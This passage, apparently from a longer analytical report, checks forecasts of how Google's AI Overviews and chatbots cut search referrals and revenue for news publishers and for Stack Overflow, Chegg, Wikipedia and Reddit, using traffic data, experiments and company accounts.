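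The large publishers' figure also supports the estimate that search referrals rose before they fell. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% across its network between December 2024 and December 2025. Large sites supply most of the network's page views. If their search traffic also fell by about 34%, it must have grown by about 18% the year before to be down only 22% over two years. The worldwide figures for November 2024 also showed 18% growth.

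By the same calculation, medium sites lost about 20% of their search traffic in the earlier year and small sites about 39%, when Google showed overviews on relatively few searches. The split between years is rough because small sites may not have followed the network average in 2025, but it suggests that many were already losing a lot of search traffic before overviews became common.

Part of the gap between the groups could come from how Chartbeat sorted the sites. If it sorted them by their size at the end of the two years, a medium site that lost most of its readers would count as small, and a small site that grew enough would no longer count as small. That would make small sites look worse than they were. Chartbeat's article doesn't give the date when it measured size.

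Local news publishers fall between these groups. The Local Media Consortium puts its members' losses at 25% to 50%, according to the Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026).

Total readership fell much less than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell from about 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, or 6%. Chartbeat considers this a normal variation after a year in which more than a billion people voted in national elections. Internal traffic rose from about 38% to 41% of page views, and dark social from about 7% to 10%. Some of the growth in dark social could be search visits recorded without a source, for example from an app, which would make the fall in search slightly smaller than it appears.

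### Other causes

Google changes its rankings several times a year, and a site that drops from second place to ninth loses most of its clicks with or without AI. In September 2023, three months before the Journal's article, Google updated its "helpful content" system, which was meant to push down pages written mainly to attract search traffic. Many small independent sites lost most of their Google visits. Only volunteers could see Google's AI answers then, so those answers can't have caused the losses.

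Google also ran a large ranking update through March and April 2024. *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*, an AdExchanger article, includes the case of Charleston Crafted, a small home improvement blog that told Bloomberg it lost 70% of its traffic between March and May that year. Google launched AI Overviews in the middle of May, so most of this loss came before nearly all of the blog's readers could have seen one.

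Rankings probably matter in 2026 as well. Most major UK news publishers became less visible in Google's results during the year, according to data from Sistrix, a company that tracks where sites appear in search results (Owen, 2026, *Most major U.K. news publishers saw Google search visibility fall in 2026*). Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, became more visible. A publisher that drops in the results while Substack rises is losing readers to other websites, which can happen without AI answers.

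The news cycle affects almost every figure that starts in 2024. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) includes a Similarweb chart in which US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The article attributes the fall to technology companies moving people from search and social media to AI. But the chart runs from an election month to a summer month, and it counts visits from all sources.

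Some readers were also leaving for reasons unrelated to search. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) used Semrush estimates to study traffic to 30 newspaper sites. Direct visits were falling before May 2024 while search referrals held steady, and both fell afterward. The timing suggests that ChatGPT, which had been available for 18 months by then, had not taken many search visits from these newspapers. It is also consistent with overviews, which launched that May, reducing search visits. But Zhao and Berman note that Google updated its rankings in August 2024, so soon after the launch that the two effects are hard to separate.

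Publishers may have made the direct losses worse by blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI systems. About three-quarters of the newspapers in the sample told OpenAI's crawlers not to visit their sites. Zhao and Berman used a difference-in-differences estimate to compare sites that blocked AI crawlers with sites that had not yet done so or never did. Traffic fell about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. They suspect that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The estimates are uncertain, and after about 20 weeks the effect was no longer statistically clear.

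Other traffic figures start before generative AI could have had any effect. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. That period began seven months before ChatGPT's release, and over two-thirds of it had passed before Google launched AI Overviews. The 55% figure doesn't show when in those three years most of the decline happened.

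It is similarly hard to tell how much AI has reduced traffic to the web as a whole. Visits to the million most popular websites fell 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, while the number of people online rose 24%, so visits per person fell 29.2%. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026), which reports these SparkToro figures, lists several possible explanations besides AI, including a move to apps, the extra time people were still spending online in 2022 because of Covid, and a revised estimate of how many people use the web.

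### How much overviews can explain

The best evidence that overviews contributed is the kind of publisher that lost the most traffic. Sites offering lifestyle articles or useful information, such as weather, TV listings and horoscopes, were more likely to have lost traffic, according to the report that published the 33% figure. In the trade body's survey, non-news sites likewise lost twice as much as news sites. An overview can replace a horoscope or a list of tonight's programmes more easily than a reporter's account of breaking news.

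Agarwal and Sen found that an overview cuts clicks on a search by about 40%. At that rate, overviews would have removed 8% of all clicks in July 2025 if they appeared on 20% of searches, and 17% a year later if they appeared on 41%. That growth would have reduced clicks by about 9%, from 92 to 83 for every 100 without overviews, whereas publishers' search referrals fell 40%.

The 41% figure dates from early 2026, and Google may have shown overviews more often by the summer. If they appeared on 60% of searches, the fall in traffic over the year would be about 18%. Even if they appeared on every search by July 2026, the fall would be only 35%. AI Mode, at its recent share of searches, would add about two percentage points. On the experiment's figures, then, Google's AI answers can't account for all of a 40% fall in one year.

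The 60% fall at small publishers is even harder to explain by AI overviews. In the experiment, an overview at the top of the page cut clicks on the first ordinary result by 48%. Even a small site that always ranked first, on searches that always showed an overview, would have lost only about half its visits.

Google says that people are searching more, so a fall in searches doesn't explain the rest of the loss. If clicks per search fell 9%, publishers must also have lost about a third of their share of the remaining clicks to end up with 60% of their earlier search traffic (0.91 × 0.66 ≈ 0.60). Their rankings may have dropped, or people may have searched less for news and more for other things. Sites such as Substack presumably gained some of these clicks.

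There is good reason to think that overviews did more harm than this estimate suggests. Agarwal and Sen studied US adults on desktop computers, whereas Chartbeat's publishers have readers worldwide, many of them on phones. One overview can fill a phone screen, so more people may stop there. If overviews cut clicks by 60% instead of 40%, their spread from 20% to 41% of searches would reduce publishers' search traffic by about 14% in a year, still only about a third of the actual fall.

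The experiment also measured an average across all websites. Publishers depend heavily on informational searches, where overviews did nearly all their damage, and an overview may appear on far more than 41% of the searches that lead to a recipe or a health page. Participants were also in the experiment for two weeks at most. Someone who has found for a year that Google's answer is good enough may stop looking at the links. The experiment would miss this part of the effect, because briefly hiding overviews can't undo that habit.

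Overviews probably caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in the year to July 2026. The lower figure comes directly from the experiment, and the upper one allows for overviews becoming more common by the summer and affecting publishers somewhat more than other sites. The rest of the fall came from Google's rankings, changes in what people wanted to read and perhaps other AI tools, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

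The publishers were right that they would lose Google traffic. The size of their forecast was about right for large publishers up to the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 the loss since the launch had passed 40% in Chartbeat's data, and small publishers had passed 40% earlier. The publishers set no date, so their timing can't be wrong, but after a year the loss was only half the smallest they had predicted. They were only partly right about the cause. Overviews alone would have taken about a sixth of publishers' clicks by early 2026, somewhat less than the 20% at the bottom of the forecast range, and other changes that the publishers hadn't included pushed the total into that range. However, Google has still not shown AI answers as widely as SGE did in Agile's test, so the condition for the forecast has not been fully met.

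### The 2026 forecast of a further 43% fall

In January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, published a new forecast based on a survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, carried out in November and December 2025. On average, they expected search traffic to fall 43% over the next three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75%, and a few expected to lose less than 20%.

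This forecast is easier to check than the one in the Journal because it has a size and a deadline, at the end of 2028 or the start of 2029, and doesn't depend on what Google does. Chartbeat's count for November 2025, published in the same report as the survey, is a natural starting point. For the forecast to come true, search referrals would have to fall from 79 to about 45, on the scale where May 2023 is 100.

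A 43% fall over three years is about 17% a year, half the rate of the year before the survey, so the media leaders expected the decline to slow. The first results suggest that it hasn't slowed as much as they expected. Search's share of North American page views fell from 16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, which is a 25% fall in search traffic if total traffic stayed the same. The forecast will be more accurate than a prediction of no change if search traffic falls by more than 21.5%, and on that estimate North American publishers have already lost that much with more than two years to go. But most of the fall came at the start of 2026, and the share has since stayed at 12% or 13%.

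Other forecasts have earlier deadlines. In an August 2026 poll of newspaper executives, about two-thirds expected search referrals to fall by at least 25% over the next 12 months, and none expected growth. The Lenfest Institute, which helped run the poll, thought this might be too pessimistic, partly because search trends look much better for the kinds of articles that local papers publish. The Association of Online Publishers, a UK trade body, studied eight leading British publishers and predicted that their Google search traffic would halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). If that means half of the mid-2026 level, their losses would have to be steeper than the 40% in Chartbeat's latest year.

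The three-year forecast can be checked in November 2028, when the US will hold another presidential election. If the election brings readers to news sites, as the last one seems to have done, search referrals will look healthier than they are.

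## Forecasts for sites that mainly answer questions: Stack Overflow, Chegg and Wikipedia

If AI answers replace horoscopes and TV listings more easily than news stories, sites that mainly answer questions should have lost the most. Three looked especially exposed: Stack Overflow, where volunteers answer programmers' questions; Chegg, which sells students subscriptions to homework help; and Wikipedia.

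AI could take readers from these sites if people asked ChatGPT instead of searching or, from May 2024, searched on Google and read only the AI Overview.

### Two opposite forecasts for Stack Overflow

In 2023 Elon Musk called what was happening to Stack Overflow "death by LLM", according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

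Stack Overflow, however, predicted in a 2023 post about its traffic that AI tools would cause "a surge of new problems to be solved" and bring more people into programming, who would then ask questions on the site. It also pointed out that in its survey of 90,000 coders, 77% were favourable towards AI tools but only 42% trusted their accuracy.

The two forecasts disagreed about direction, so they can be checked against Stack Overflow's public question counts even though neither gave a number or a date. The developer Daniel Lockyer published a chart of the monthly totals in August 2026. The yearly figures below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

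| Period | New questions | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, so extending that trend is a fairer benchmark than assuming no change. It fell 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year. At that rate, people would have posted about 820,000 questions in 2025, but they posted 87% fewer.

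These counts leave out deleted questions, but the Citizen's figures show a fall of about 98% with or without them. With deleted questions included, the monthly total went from around 300,000 at the start of the pandemic to just under 7,000 in December 2025. Without them, it went from 182,854 in April 2020 to 3,314. These figures don't support PPC Land's argument that the true fall is probably steeper than the chart shows because moderators and users have had more time to delete old posts.

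Deletions make the question counts for the latest months uncertain. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives 1,304 questions for July 2026 instead of 1,442, perhaps because people had deleted some in the meantime.

### How much of the decline was ChatGPT's doing

Stack Overflow had problems besides generative AI. Its moderators were strict, and in a sample of 968 posts from new users, 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025) adds that programmers were moving to Discord and Telegram groups and to video, and that the product had stopped improving.

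Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) used a difference-in-differences estimate in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* to separate ChatGPT's effect from causes like these. They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow up to June 2023 with posts on four forums where they expected ChatGPT to be a poorer substitute. Two were the Russian and Chinese counterparts of Stack Overflow, and two were for mathematics. If programmers had lost interest in posting questions online, the Russian and Chinese forums should have declined too.

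Posting fell much further on Stack Overflow than on the comparison forums, with an estimated relative drop of 15.6% (−0.17 in natural logarithms). Some people on the comparison forums probably used ChatGPT too, which would make this an underestimate of its effect. Voting on posts didn't change significantly, so ChatGPT didn't seem to be removing only the bad ones.

*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports a later estimate that posts on the site fell 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most, presumably because chatbots had the most text about those languages to learn from. A separate 2024 comparison by Burtch and colleagues also found that Stack Overflow's losses were concentrated in topics that ChatGPT handled well.

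The annual totals fit the 25% figure. Questions fell 41% in 2023, when the old trend would have produced a 15% fall, so the total was about 30% below the trend.

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says the decline since early 2023 is mostly in simple questions and that people still bring complex ones to the site. His claim has some support, since the questions that remained after ChatGPT's launch were harder and better documented. But at the rate so far in 2026, the site will get about 21,000 questions this year, 1.6% of its 2022 total. Unless over 98% of the 2022 questions were simple, the site has lost many of the hard ones too.

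Programmers' lack of trust in AI didn't protect Stack Overflow either. One likely reason is that they can check an AI answer by running the code, which takes less time than waiting for a stranger to reply.

Losing beginners could have longer-lasting effects than the drop in questions. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow. Where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT launched, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. Most of the network's experts started by asking a basic question, so the drop in newcomers should eventually leave it with fewer experts.

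### A forum without questions and a company with rising revenue

Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, bought Stack Overflow for about $1.8 billion in June 2021. The Citizen reports that the company's revenue rose from $94 million in the year ending March 2023 to $98 million the next year and $115 million the year after. Its trading loss shrank from $84 million to $22 million over the same period, while the number of new questions collapsed.

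Stack Overflow sells companies a private version of its question-and-answer software and licenses its archive to AI developers. Neither source of income currently depends on programmers visiting the public site, although the archive may lose value as it ages.

Prosus has written off $1.178 billion, or 68%, of the price it paid for Stack Overflow. It attributed the write-downs to higher interest rates and a weak economy. According to The Citizen, Prosus paid too much during a pandemic boom, so the write-downs are poor evidence of AI's effect on the site.

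In October 2026, Stack Overflow called reports of its death exaggerated. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), an executive argued that the public site was only one part of the business. The company also acknowledged that 64% of people in its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions. Musk was right about the forum's decline and its main cause, and he made the prediction in 2023, early enough for it to be useful. He was wrong if he meant the company rather than the forum. Stack Overflow's own forecast that it would get more questions was wrong from the year it was made.

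### Chegg's warning and the market's forecast

In May 2023, Chegg told investors that ChatGPT was hurting its new customer growth. Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in a day.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so the fall can be read as a forecast that Chegg's future profits would be worth about half of what investors had thought the day before. That forecast covered the direction, rough size and cause of the change, but not its timing.

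A slowdown in new customers can look minor at first because existing subscribers keep paying. For example, a service with 1,000 subscribers that loses 40% of them every year as students graduate needs 400 new ones a year to stay the same size. If sign-ups halve, it has 800 subscribers after one year, 680 after two and 608 after three, and eventually settles at 500. Chegg's warning was about sign-ups, so investors heard about the problem before most of the damage reached its revenue.

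Chegg's quarterly revenue fell by 65% in two years. Chegg (2025) reported revenue of $78 million for the third quarter of 2025, down 42% from a year earlier, which implies about $134 million in the third quarter of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $46.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), and Chegg expects it to fall again in the fourth quarter.

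Chegg said that fewer visits had meant fewer new subscribers and, because sessions on its other services also fell, less advertising revenue. It has responded by cutting costs, restructuring and moving into courses in work skills. The cuts have limited its losses, but sales have kept falling sharply. StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) reports that Chegg's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was 6.1% of revenue, compared with 13.8% a year earlier, while revenue fell 50.7%.

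Huxiu puts Chegg's market value in August 2026 at 99% below its peak. This figure exaggerates the effect of AI, because the peak came in early 2021, when students were studying at home and ChatGPT didn't exist. Even so, the investors who halved Chegg's share price in May 2023 correctly expected it to decline but underestimated how far.

AI Overviews can't easily explain all of Chegg's lost revenue. They reduced clicks by 40% in the randomised experiment. At that rate, Chegg would keep 60% of its search visits even if an overview appeared on every search, but it kept only 35% of its revenue. Many students must have stopped needing the service itself, as the 2023 warning suggested.

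### How Wikipedia's readers changed

Wikipedia seemed just as easy to replace. A chatbot can explain photosynthesis or list a film's cast, and AI Overviews often use Wikipedia as a source. The site also gets 70–80% of its incoming traffic from search, according to industry estimates that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite.

But PPC Land reports, from Wikimedia data, that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by only 8% over a year. Total visits rose because crawler visits grew by more than human visits fell, so anyone who judged the prediction by total visits would have got the direction wrong.

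The 8% fall has more than one cause. To isolate the part due to AI Overviews, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched each English article to the German and French articles on the same subject, since an event such as a singer winning a prize should raise interest in all three languages. They then compared how search referrals changed after the US launch, before AI Overviews reached Germany and France, and treated the English articles' extra fall as the effect of AI Overviews. Their October 2026 revision covers about 500,000 articles.

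In an invented example, an English article gets 1,000 search visits a month before AI Overviews launch and 900 afterwards, while the German version goes from 200 to 190. The English article has kept 90% of its visits and the German one 95%. Without AI Overviews, the English article would probably have kept 95% too, so the estimated effect is a fall of about 5% (0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.95).

The actual falls in search referrals to English articles were close to that, at 5.45% and 4.82%. These estimates assume that the editions would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which nobody can test directly. For instance, a US presidential election could have brought extra readers to English articles and hidden part of the fall.

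The estimates are also low because the design treats all readers of English Wikipedia as if they had AI Overviews. Many live outside the United States, and Google didn't release the feature in Britain and India until August 2024, or in more than 100 countries until that October. Even Americans saw an overview on only some searches.

Suppose 60% of English Wikipedia's search visits came from people who had AI Overviews, overviews appeared on 20% of their searches, and each overview cut clicks by 40%. Search referrals would then fall by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4.8%. The 60% is a guess, but this rough calculation shows that the 5% result for Wikipedia and the 40% result from the experiment are compatible.

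### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

An earlier version of the same paper, dated April 2026, estimated the effect at about 15%. It compared 52,262 English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It counted all page views, not just search referrals, and measured the effect from the start of Google's US test on 22 March 2024.

The 15% figure depended on subtracting view counts instead of percentages. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. The average article in the four comparison languages fell from 153.5 to 132.7, a loss of about 21. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves about 221 views, which is 15% of 1,458.

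In percentage terms, though, the English articles lost 16.6% of their views and the others lost 13.5%, so most of the fall was common to both groups. In a small edition, a 13.5% fall is only 21 views, so subtracting those views removed very little of the shared fall from the English figure. Comparing the percentages instead gives an effect of 3.6%. The researchers' check with a model of proportional changes gave 3.5%, and another that weighted popular articles more heavily gave 8.1%.

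The researchers counted views because advertising income depends on them, and they cited work showing that estimates based on logarithms can get the direction of an effect wrong when the groups differ greatly in size. Their revision counted search referrals instead of views and used different comparison languages. We can't tell from the two versions alone how much each change contributed, but the percentages suggest that the April figure was too high even on its own data.

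The April paper also found the largest falls for articles about culture (19.6%) and the smallest for science and technology (7.4%). A short summary plausibly satisfies someone looking up an actor more often than someone trying to understand a theorem. But these percentages have the same problem as the 15% figure.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's method leaves out most of ChatGPT's effect, because people in all these countries were using chatbots during the period. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 45,386 US households. Those that took up ChatGPT searched a little more on Google, Bing and Yahoo at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks their weekly searches had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average.

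This effect is larger than the one researchers found in the records from 2022 to 2024, though the households chose when to start using ChatGPT and may have changed their habits for other reasons. When OpenAI gave people without accounts access to its search feature in February 2025, existing users showed no detectable overall change in their searches on conventional engines, but the households that had searched least before cut back by 36%. If ChatGPT does reduce searching, that could explain part of the gap between Wikipedia's 8% fall in human traffic and the 5% estimate, though the two figures cover different periods and count different things.

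### Reddit kept its questions

Reddit's discussion groups also depend on people asking and answering one another's questions. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared monthly posts in groups where people ask factual questions, which chatbots can answer most directly, with monthly posts in control groups. The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4% at ChatGPT's launch, so the study would easily have detected a fall as large as Stack Overflow's 25%.

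The same paper cites a conflicting study, Gao and Hahn (2025), which found an 8.3% decline in Reddit's advice groups. The citing paper's own estimates cover the period around the launch, and the largest changes in the factual groups came later, so the estimates are of little use for judging 2025 or 2026.

Reddit may even have gained from AI answers, which often cite it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that comments there increased. But comments measure activity among people already on the site, and can rise while fewer readers arrive from search.

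Techzine quotes a technology specialist, Zaitsev, who thinks engineers go to Reddit to discuss subjects they care about with other people, but that a "soul-less robot" is good enough for technical answers. He adds that chatbots are poor at problems nobody has solved before, so people will still need somewhere to ask about them.

### Why the outcomes differ

A site seems to lose more visits when AI answers can replace more of its product. The lost visits reduce its income only if that income depends on traffic.

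| Site | What an AI answer can replace | Does income depend on visits? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Nearly everything the person asking wants | Only partly | Questions down about 98% from 2022 to 2026; revenue up 22% in the two years to March 2025 |
| Chegg | Nearly everything the student pays for | Yes | Revenue down 65% in the two years to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Wikipedia | Quick facts, but not the full article or its sources | No, it sells neither adverts nor subscriptions | Human traffic down 8% in a year |
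| Reddit | Facts, but not the discussion | Yes, mostly through advertising | No clear fall in factual questions after ChatGPT's launch |

The last column mixes questions, revenue and visits, so the sites can't be ranked exactly. Posting a question also takes far more effort than reading a page. A programmer who switches from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT avoids writing a post that moderators will accept and then waiting hours for an answer, while someone who switches from Wikipedia saves one click. This may explain much of the difference between Stack Overflow's 98% and Wikipedia's 8%, even though a chatbot can answer both kinds of question.

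Whether AI answers cite a site probably matters less than whether they can replace it. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Reference and developer sites did get a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, but a site would need a share nearly six times as large for a ChatGPT session to bring it as many visits as a Google search. The comparison is rough, because a session can include several questions, some of which aren't attempts to look things up. Wikipedia still lost readers even though AI answers cite it heavily, and Stack Overflow's content helped train the models that programmers now use instead.

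## The forecast of $2 billion a year in lost advertising revenue

Stack Overflow earned more money as people asked fewer questions on it, while Chegg lost both visitors and revenue, so forecasts of revenue need to be checked separately from forecasts of usage. The best-known revenue forecast came from Raptive, which sells advertising for about 5,000 independent websites, including many food blogs.

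In March 2024 Trishla Ostwal reported in the trade magazine Adweek that Raptive estimated Google's SGE could cost publishers "as much as $2 billion annually" in advertising revenue. On 13 May, the day before Google launched AI Overviews, the Washington Post repeated the figure in *As Google AI search rolls out to more people* and added that some websites could lose up to two-thirds of their traffic.

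### From 1,000 search terms to $2 billion

Marc McCollum, the Raptive executive behind the estimate, told Ostwal how the company had estimated the lost traffic. In September 2023 and again in February 2024, Raptive compared Google's ordinary results page with the SGE version for the 1,000 search terms that brought its clients the most visitors. Some terms produced no AI answer, while others produced one with or without links to Raptive's clients. An in-house program gave each page an expected click-through rate, and Raptive averaged the change.

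Raptive estimated that search visits would fall 25% across its network, with falls of 29% for travel and family sites and 20% for food sites. Like Agile, it had to guess how often people would click on links in or below an AI answer. It may also have underestimated the loss because it used the most popular search terms, which tend to be short, and Google shows AI answers more often on long questions.

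The two-thirds figure seems to belong to an earlier version of SGE. McCollum wrote in *What Google's new AI Overviews means for Raptive creators and publishers* that SGE "in its original form" was likely to affect 66% of search traffic. Google then showed fewer long answers, made the links more prominent and answered fewer questions about food, and Raptive lowered its estimate to 25%. The Post gave two-thirds as the worst case for some sites, next to the $2 billion total, so a reader could easily have thought both came from the same scenario.

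Neither article explains how Raptive turned lost visits into dollars. The simplest reconstruction is that every search visit earns the same amount from adverts:

Lost revenue = advertising revenue from search visits × share of search visits lost

If publishers lost 25% of their search visits, a $2 billion loss implies that they earned $8 billion a year from those visits. If search also supplied 40% of all their visits, as it did for Easy Family Recipes, a blog in the Post's story, their total advertising revenue was about $20 billion. Raptive was then forecasting a 10% fall in that total. If publishers lost 66% of their search visits, a $2 billion loss implies that they earned only about $3 billion a year from them.

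A rough check suggests that $8 billion is possible. At two cents a visit, the rate for the invented gardening site, publishers would need 400 billion search visits a year to earn that much. Agarwal and Sen measured 0.62 clicks per search without overviews. At that rate, Google's 5 trillion searches in 2024 would produce about 3 trillion clicks, and publishers with adverts would need roughly 13% of them.

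The rest of Raptive's forecast was vague about who would lose the money and when. Ostwal applied the loss to "the publishing industry" and the Post applied it to "creators", which could be a much smaller group. McCollum gave no year and said only that the loss depended on Google fully rolling out SGE. The wording "as much as" made $2 billion an upper limit, but soon after AI Overviews launched, McCollum told Digiday that the figure was perhaps at the "very low end". He thought AI Overviews looked much more extreme than the test version, though he said it was hard to tell without more data from Google.

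### What Raptive stood to gain

Raptive loses money when its clients lose visitors. In 2024 it was also seeking compensation on their behalf, and a large estimate of the damage strengthens such a claim. McCollum wrote in his post that the company had approached all the major AI labs to seek a deal, was looking at legal options and was lobbying in Washington. He asked site owners to sign an agreement that would let Raptive represent them.

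However, Raptive cut its traffic estimate by more than half when Google improved the product, and told its clients. Others without Raptive's data gave similar figures. Ross Hudgens of Siege Media, a search marketing agency, told the Post that he expected a loss of at least 10% to 20%. Agarwal and Sen later found in their experiment that AI Overviews reduced total clicks by about a sixth, which is within his range.

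Google told Ostwal that it was too early to estimate the effect on traffic because the design was still changing. This was a fair objection to the 66% figure, which was out of date within months.

### Is there an industry total to check it against?

Raptive didn't say which publishers its forecast covered, so no industry total corresponds to it exactly. Even with a total for the right publishers, testing the forecast would require an estimate of what they would have earned without AI answers, because advertising budgets rise and fall with the economy and elections, and advertisers move money between websites, social media and television.

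Results from companies that place adverts on other people's websites are mixed and give only a partial picture. Revenue at Google Network, Google's business in this area, fell year on year in the third quarter of 2025 while Google's search advertising grew, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Teads, another advertising company, wrote off the last of its goodwill (the extra value it had recorded for businesses it bought) after AI summaries cut publishers' page views.

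Magnite runs an exchange where advertisers bid for publishers' space. *Magnite net income gains 70% to $34m* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's business in display adverts on websites and apps grew 5% in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes apps, which don't depend on Google searches, so it doesn't show that websites are safe. Magnite's streaming television business grew 39%, so advertisers' extra money was mostly going outside websites and apps.

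### Traffic and revenue at named companies

Company accounts are a better test because they show what happened to both visits and money at the same publisher. The table gives changes from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Visitors | Advertising revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis (CNET, IGN, PCMag) | Google referrals −37% | Advertising and performance marketing −7.7% | −5.6% |
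| People Inc. (PEOPLE, Allrecipes, Investopedia) | Visits to its 19 main sites −26% | Digital advertising −8% | Digital +2%; with print −5% |
| USA TODAY Co. (formerly Gannett) | Monthly visitors −14% | Adverts that depend on search visitors −32% | −7.4% |

Performance marketing means adverts and links that pay when a reader buys something or signs up.

Ziff Davis had already lost 23% of its Google referrals in the previous year, which brings the two-year fall to about 51%. Vivek Shah, its chief executive, told analysts that the company was "not planning on a search recovery". In the latest year, its advertising revenue fell only about a fifth as fast as its Google referrals. Some of the fall in revenue had nothing to do with Google. The company's health division shrank partly because its site MedPage Today lost market share.

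People Inc. gives the clearest view of the change because it publishes Google's share of its visits. Press Gazette reports that the share fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2024 to 34% a year later and 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Total visits fell 17% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to AdExchanger. For every 100 visits in early 2025, there were therefore 83 a year later. Visits from Google fell from 34 to about 21, a drop of 39%, while visits from other sources fell from 66 to about 62. Google accounted for about 13 of the 17 lost visits.

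People Inc. attributes the fall in visits primarily to "AI-oriented search and content discovery experiences", and says that AI Overviews had reached a penetration of 82% by the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). If that means 82% of its searches show an overview, and each overview cuts clicks by 40%, overviews would have removed about 33% of its Google traffic since the launch. The actual loss was larger. People Inc. lost half its Google search traffic in the two years to the end of 2025 (AdExchanger, *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*), and by August 2026 it was reporting a further year-on-year fall of 40% (Fernandez, 2026, *People Inc. says Google search traffic is down 40%*, citing Digiday). Overviews are probably the largest single cause, but changes in rankings and readers' habits must have contributed too.

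Through most of this decline, People Inc.'s digital revenue kept growing, though more and more slowly.

| Quarter | Visits to main sites, on the year before | Digital revenue, on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | −13% | +14% |
| First quarter of 2026 | −17% | +8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −26% | +2% |

The company's digital revenue grew 2% in the latest quarter because of licensing, the fees that Apple News, AI companies and others pay to use its articles. Licensing revenue rose 49%, or about $17 million, to $52.7 million, while digital revenue as a whole rose by about $5 million. Without the extra licensing money, digital revenue would have fallen by about 4%. Total revenue fell mainly because print revenue dropped 16%, which has little to do with Google.

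At USA TODAY Co., the income most exposed to search is "indirect" digital advertising, which the company sells through automated auctions and recommendation links. It fell 32%, from about $147 million a year to about $100 million. The company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner, and a Google rule against sites that interfere with the browser's back button, but didn't say how much each had cost. It is also suing Google for $901 million, so it has a reason to stress Google's role.

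News Corp, which publishes The Times and The Sun in Britain and The Wall Street Journal in the US, had a record quarter to September 2026. Group revenue rose 6% and net income rose 43%, but profit at its News Media division fell 40% to $18 million, a fall also mentioned in Rijo's report on Ziff Davis. The group also owns book publishing and property websites, so its overall growth is weak evidence about newspapers' search traffic.

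Search's share of traffic to The New York Times also fell, from almost 44% to 36.5% in the three years to April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But the newspaper gets most of its revenue from subscriptions, and losing search visitors takes longer to reduce subscription revenue than advertising revenue.

### Why money falls more slowly than visits

One reason is that the lost visits were often worth less than other visits. Mike Reed, the chief executive of USA TODAY Co., said that search visitors earned the lowest price per thousand advert views of any group. Someone who comes to check one fact sees one page and a few adverts. Raptive's calculation, as reconstructed above, gives all search visits the same value, so it would overstate the loss if the visits that AI removes are the least valuable ones.

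The price of the remaining adverts can also rise. VideoWeek (2026) quotes a People Inc. executive as saying there was less and less quality content on the web and that "quality is commanding a premium". In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc. had 26% fewer visits but only 8% less digital advertising revenue, so it earned about 24% more per visit. Some of that revenue may come from adverts that appear away from its main sites, which would make the true rise smaller. It would have needed about 35% more per visit to keep advertising revenue level.

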